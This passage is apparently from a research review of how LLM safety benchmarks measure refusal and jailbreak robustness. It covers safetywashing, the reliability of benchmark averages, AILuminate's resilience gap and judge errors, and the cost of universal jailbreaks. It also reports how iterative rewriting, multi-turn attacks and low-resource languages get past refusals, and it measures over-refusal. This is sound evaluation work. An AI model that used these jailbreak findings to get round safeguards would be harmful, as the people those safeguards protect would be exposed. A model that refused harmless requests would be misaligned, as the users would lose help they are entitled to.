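Safety rankings may also partly reflect general capability. According to Desai and colleagues, Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024) found that rankings on many safety benchmarks closely follow it. Developers could therefore report progress in safety when their models had only become more capable.

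In the newer data, this problem affects benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, which agreed more with capability tests than with each other. Desai and colleagues don't list refusal among these concepts. The agreement between AgentHarm and the jailbreak prompts also remained after adjusting for general knowledge, so knowledge alone doesn't explain it. But ability can still affect how models rank under a particular shift, as the results for ciphers and Somali suggested.

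Averaging several safety benchmarks is one possible way to handle disagreement between them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how far such an average can be trusted. It ran six models on four benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times and combine its answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so the results apply to refusal of harmful requests only by analogy.

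For the five models with complete results, Gringras estimated that the reliability of their average scores, meaning the share of the variation that reflects lasting differences between the models, was 0.25. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking would stay the same with other benchmarks and scaffolds, and 0 would mean that it depended entirely on which ones were chosen. The largest source of variation, at 59% of the random variance, was that different models did well on different benchmarks.

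However, the 95% interval for the reliability runs from 0 to 0.88. Five models are too few to tell whether the true value is closer to 0, which would make the average worthless for ranking models, or to 0.88, which would make it very good. This result is therefore not evidence that safety averages are meaningless, but this average is too uncertain to be the basis for choosing between models. Gringras estimates that twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the reliability only to about 0.51.

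The study also shows that an average can hide a change in the models' ranking. One scaffold, which splits a question into parts and hands them to separate copies of the model, hardly changed the average score on the sycophancy questions. But Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points, and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

### When the order stops mattering

Even a stable ranking is of little use if the models end up with similar scores. Golchin and Wetter continued their experiment by giving the rewriting model its failed attempts and asking for a new version. After three rewrites, the attack success rate on AdvBench was between 93% and 100% for every model. After five rewrites on HarmBench, it was between 90% and 93%, although the ten models had started more than 35 points apart. The choice of model therefore made almost no difference to an attacker who kept trying, much as it made little difference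 among open-weight models after tampering.

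## What would a benchmark have to do to measure robustness?

A benchmark that sends each request once, in plain English, cannot show how a model responds when someone keeps rewriting the request, however many requests the benchmark contains. Measuring robustness requires a different design, and researchers have already built most of its parts, though largely in separate benchmarks.

### A stated set of changes and a stated budget

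Worst-case robustness is only defined relative to a set of changes, so a benchmark has to specify which changes it includes and how much effort the attacker may use. Few benchmarks are this explicit about their limits. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of their 210 safety benchmarks documented limitations such as data contamination.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs the AILuminate safety benchmarks, has tried to choose attacks systematically. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) describe version 0.7 of its jailbreak method in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They argue that benchmarks often pick attacks without a clear reason, so well-known styles dominate and developers may overfit to them. They instead assign each attack to exactly one category, based on how the prompt manipulates the model, and sample several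 variants from each category. An auditor can then see which kinds of attack a benchmark lacks.

MLCommons (2026) describes version 0.7 as "not a Benchmark release", so it has no scores. The categories also cover only single messages, not conversations or changes to the model's weights. When Cisco tested 15 models, the attack success rates for one message and for several turns differed by more than 15 percentage points in eight of them. Over several turns, Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18% to 73%, while Nova Lite's fell by 35 points.

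The attacker's budget can be a number of tries, an amount of computing or a sum of money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates the cost in dollars of reliably jailbreaking four closed models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

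A price is easy to compare with what a real attacker could afford. However, it is the price of the attacks these researchers tried, so someone with a better attack would pay less. It also doesn't carry over to open-weight models, since copies with the refusals removed are free to download.

### The same requests with and without attack

A robustness gap is only interpretable if the direct and shifted scores come from the same requests. The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark is built this way. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, which introduced version 0.5, define its main measure as

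Resilience Gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack.

This is the robustness gap, except that it counts every answer that breaks no safety rule, so a safe partial answer gets the same credit as a refusal.

The researchers sent 1,200 requests in 12 categories to 39 open-weight models, then applied every attack tactic to every request. The average safe rate fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. No model scored better overall under attack, and 35 of the 39 received a lower grade. MLCommons published the results without naming the models, so nobody can use them to choose a model. Papers for versions 0.7 and 1.0 followed in 2026.

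The gap between a model's safe rates with and without an attack should be reported alongside both rates, because a small gap can accompany a low safe rate. Sexual content had the smallest gap of any category, 6.4 points, but also the lowest safe rate under attack, 52.9%, because its rate was only 59.3% without the attack. Grades should also be read alongside the safe rates, because they are relative to a reference model. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* can grade a model "Good" even if it gives unsafe answers to 23% of requests.

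The gap is also an average that weights every tactic equally, so adding weak attacks makes it smaller. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not assess risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

The judge is a bigger problem. On a test set of 921 items altered with the attack techniques, it missed 17.1% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. In the test without attacks, it rated only 20.1% of all answers unsafe, so it cannot have flagged safe answers as often there. Its error rate must therefore depend on whether the request contains an attack.

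This could have a large effect on the gap. If the test-set error rates also hold for the main results under attack, the true share of unsafe answers there is about 19%, not the measured 40%. If the judge missed the same share of unsafe answers to direct requests but wrongly flagged only 5% of the safe ones, the true rate without attack would also be about 19%, and judge errors would account for the entire gap. This is unlikely, because many other experiments have found that attacks work, but the 19.8-point gap is still not a reliable measure of how much safety the models lost. Maple and colleagues recommend checking the judge separately for each kind of attack, which would address this problem.

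### Requests that keep their meaning

A gap counts as a loss of robustness only if the changed request is still for the same harmful thing and the model can understand it. AILuminate's judge is given the original request with each answer, so it can detect answers that no longer serve the original purpose. It can't determine whether an answer is safe because the model used good judgement or because it misunderstood the request. For most of the tactics, at least one model was safer with the attack than without it, and Goel and colleagues suggest that confusion may sometimes be the reason. Testing harmless requests altered in the same way would help to show whether it is, as it did in Somali.

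A benchmark can also check requests before it uses them. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses a language model to write harmful requests based on documented incidents involving AI. Each request must pass a structural check that it belongs in the benchmark, a check that the source material supports its label, and a quality rating by a language model. These checks are practical to run on thousands of prompts, but a model may pass requests that people would find ambiguous. The matched prompts in *How I Aligned Your Model* also came from an automatic process, and human raters rejected 35% of the "harmless" labels they checked. A benchmark therefore needs people to read a sample from each kind of change.

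### Harmless requests in the score

The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is meant to prevent a model from scoring highest by refusing everything. It tests models on harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm, then averages the refusal rate on the harmful requests with the compliance rate on the harmless ones, giving refusal more weight. It also includes adversarial requests, and it runs open-weight models without a safety classifier, as someone who downloaded them could.

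A single combined score can hide indiscriminate refusal. Suppose a benchmark used a weighted arithmetic mean, with 70% of the weight on refusing harmful requests and 30% on answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 70, while one that refused 65% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 69.5. Publishing the two rates separately avoids this problem.

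The index also covers only harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out dual-use requests, which would best test whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A benchmark would also need to reword or translate harmless requests in the same way as harmful ones, since over-refusal can change with the form of a request as much as refusal does.

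### Repeated answers and uncertainty

Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, published a test of 15 open-weight models in December 2026. According to the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网, 2026), Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times with each model acting as an agent in an isolated environment. The models complied in about 15% of runs, but 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five tries.

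For the weakest model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the rate rose from 44.2% to 68.3%. If every request had a 44.2% chance of succeeding on each try, about 95% of requests would have succeeded at least once in five independent tries, so the failures were concentrated on some of the requests. Some models also acted first and refused afterwards. A judge that read only the final message would have counted these as refusals.

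Arena's requests come from real users, so they represent natural requests better than most benchmarks do. But nobody replied to the models during the test, so the test doesn't show what happens when a user argues with a refusal.

Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions. These benchmarks typically give a single figure without a confidence interval, and some call it a probability. In safety engineering, a probability of failure also has to account for variation in the environment and for failures that occur together. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

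Yu and colleagues suggest combining a benchmark result with how common each topic is in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real messages on the topic

For Claude 3 Haiku and sexual content, which made up 5.93% of messages in WildChat, the formula gives (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 = 0.0090, or about 9,000 unrefused requests per million messages. It gives about 1,500 for violence and extremism and only 11 for self-harm. (The paper's own table seems to have the figures for sexual content and violence the wrong way round.)

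The formula helps decide which failures matter most in practice, but it assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark ones, which is the level claim. If a model refuses 98% of benchmark requests but only 96% of real ones, it complies with 4% of real requests rather than 2%, so the true figure is twice the calibrated one.

### Private and newly written prompts

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, keeps the benchmark items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of training data. Outsiders therefore can't check the quality of the prompts. Golchin and Wetter could discover how repetitive AdvBench is only because its prompts are public.

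SSP-Bench instead generates new prompts for each test. A small panel of models answers each candidate prompt, and the results steer the generator towards prompts that some models fail and others pass. The final selection favours prompts that are difficult, varied and unlike those in existing benchmarks, but gives most weight to disagreement between models. If a share p of the models respond safely to a prompt, its disagreement score is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when half of them do and zero when all or none do.

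Deniz and colleagues ranked 24 models on the new safety prompts and compared this ranking with one from fixed tests. They used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. When the fixed score was an average of nine safety tests, τ was −0.016, meaning about 49% of pairs were in the same order. When they dropped two tests of whether a model's output contains harmful language, leaving seven tests of refusal, τ rose to 0.670, with about 83% of pairs in the same order.

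The same kind of split removed the apparent reversal in *aiXamine*, an earlier benchmark from the same group. The problem in SSP-Bench was that it averaged unlike tests. The refusal tests themselves did quite well, which is some of the best evidence so far for the order claim. With 24 unrelated scores, τ would fall outside about ±0.29 only 5% of the time.

This result probably makes the fixed tests look slightly better than they are, because the researchers looked for an explanation after finding that the nine-test ranking had failed. The shift was also fairly mild. The seven tests and the new prompts both measure refusal of adversarial requests, so the result does not show that the ranking would hold for prompts that are translated or written in a cipher.

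On the new prompts, the safe rate in the Gemma 3 family fell from 93.8% for the model with 1 billion parameters to 85.5% for the one with 27 billion. The gap was only 1.1 points on the fixed tests, where nearly every model scores close to 100%. Deniz and colleagues call the drop a regression in safety, but it could partly be a gain in competence, since a very small model may fail to give usable help even when it doesn't refuse.

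SSP-Bench selects prompts on which models disagree. This makes it suitable for ranking models, but it also means the 85.5% does not estimate how often the model would respond safely in ordinary use.

Fresh prompts might also change how the models rank from one version to the next. SSP-Bench therefore reports a stability score of (1 + τ)/2, where τ compares the rankings from two independent runs. It combines this with the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than one percentage point. That is a low threshold, because on 400 prompts, two models with the same true safe rate of 90% could differ by four points by chance.

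### Changes that training did not include

New prompts can still use kinds of change that the model's safety training covered, so researchers have to test a kind it left out to learn whether refusal generalises. Studies of training methods already do this. Wu and colleagues tested past-tense requests after training on seven other framings, and *How I Aligned Your Model* tested 16 languages that its training data lacked. In both cases, this was possible because the researchers had chosen the training data.

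Benchmark designers outside a developer usually can't tell which changes it has trained on. Olmo 3 is an exception, because its training data is public. For other models, the nearest substitute is to keep the kinds of change secret. MLCommons does not publish AILuminate's attacks or even the papers they came from, but it describes the attacks privately to the owners of the tested systems so that they can fix the weaknesses. That is responsible, but those attacks no longer test generalisation in the next version of a system, so the benchmark needs a steady supply of new ones.

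### Fixed prompts or attackers who adapt

Researchers disagree about whether any fixed set of prompts can measure robustness. One side points out that a real attacker studies the model and changes the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attacks adapted to each defence broke most of the published defences it tested, including many whose original papers reported almost no successful attacks. The results for TAR and RepNoise, two safeguards against fine-tuning, were similar.

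Public contests are one way to test against attackers who adapt. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, which let participants attack 24 models, the attack success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, an attacker who made about 230 attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

Defenders of fixed prompts reply that contests are expensive and hard to compare. A lower attack success rate the next year could mean that the models improved or that fewer skilled people took part. Maple and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks whose attacks keep changing.

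Fixed sets can also take very little compute to run. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, looked for small subsets of prompts that rank models as the full benchmark does. They estimated how difficult each prompt is and how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones, then kept the most informative prompts. Across six benchmarks, subsets with 80% to 99.8% fewer prompts closely reproduced the rankings of models that the researchers had not used to choose the prompts. A developer could run such a subset after every change to a model.

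These subsets reproduce only the benchmark's ranking, so they share its failures under shift. A small public set is also easier to train on than a large one. The Gemma results suggest that fixed sets can miss regressions when scores are close to 100%, as they often are. On one of the six benchmarks, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%.

The critics are right about the worst case. One real failure on a fixed set is enough to show that a model is not robust, but passing does not establish that the model would withstand someone who adapts. Adaptive attacks can't establish this either, since a better attacker may come along, but passing them is stronger evidence of robustness, and they show roughly how much effort a failure takes. For comparing releases and estimating how a model treats ordinary users, the defenders have the better case, as long as the fixed set includes changed requests as well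 as direct ones. Gray Swan combines the two approaches by drawing attacks for its private benchmarks from its contests.

### A sample report card

Suppose a developer tests an open-weight model on 400 harmful requests and 400 matched harmless ones. Each request is written directly, with typos, reworded, and in Swahili. The model answers each of these four forms five times at temperature 1. The lines below use only the first answer to each form, except the line that uses all 20 answers to each request.

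| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests refused | 396 (99%) | 97.5–99.7% | Description of the baseline |
| Refused with typing errors | 388 (97%) | 94.8–98.4% | Level with typing errors |
| Refused when reworded | 352 (88%) | 84–91% | Level with this rewording |
| Refused in Swahili | 300 (75%) | 70–79% | Level in Swahili, the worst of the four forms |
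| Harmful answers in Swahili | 48 (12%) | 9–16% | Level of harm in Swahili |
| Refused in all four forms | 280 (70%) | 65–74% | Worst case with one try per form |
| All 20 answers refused | 240 (60%) | 55–65% | Worst case with five tries per form |
| Harmless direct requests refused | 12 (3%) | 1.6–5.2% | Over-refusal in direct form |
| Harmless Swahili requests refused | 60 (15%) | 12–19% | Over-refusal in Swahili |

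The first line would let the developer check later versions for regressions, but it doesn't predict the 75% in Swahili. Because the requests match, the developer can also compare results request by request. If the model stopped refusing 98 requests in Swahili and started refusing two others, the gap is 24 points, with an interval of about 20 to 28.

In Swahili the model refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, so it was worse at telling them apart. Making it more reluctant would raise the 75% refusal rate for harmful requests, but also the 15% rate for harmless ones. Of the 100 Swahili responses that were not refusals, 48 were harmful. The others may have been unusable, and a later version with better Swahili could give harmful answers in some of those cases.

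An attacker who tried each of the four forms five times would get past refusal on 40% of the requests. That is the worst case only for these forms and this number of tries. An attacker who wrote new rewordings after each refusal would probably succeed on more.

A single card cannot support the order claim. If a rival model refused 78% of the same requests in Swahili, its three-point lead over the 75% could easily be chance, since two equally good models could differ by about six points. A rival at 90% would clearly be ahead in Swahili, though not necessarily in Yoruba. If the developer used no Swahili in safety training, the 75% would be some guide to refusal rates in other languages left out of that training, but a much poorer guide if Swahili was included.

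All the intervals assume that the requests are independent and that the judge is accurate, so the card should also give the judge's error rates for each form. The card applies only to the released weights, so a tamper test would need its own line stating how much training data and compute the attacker could use.
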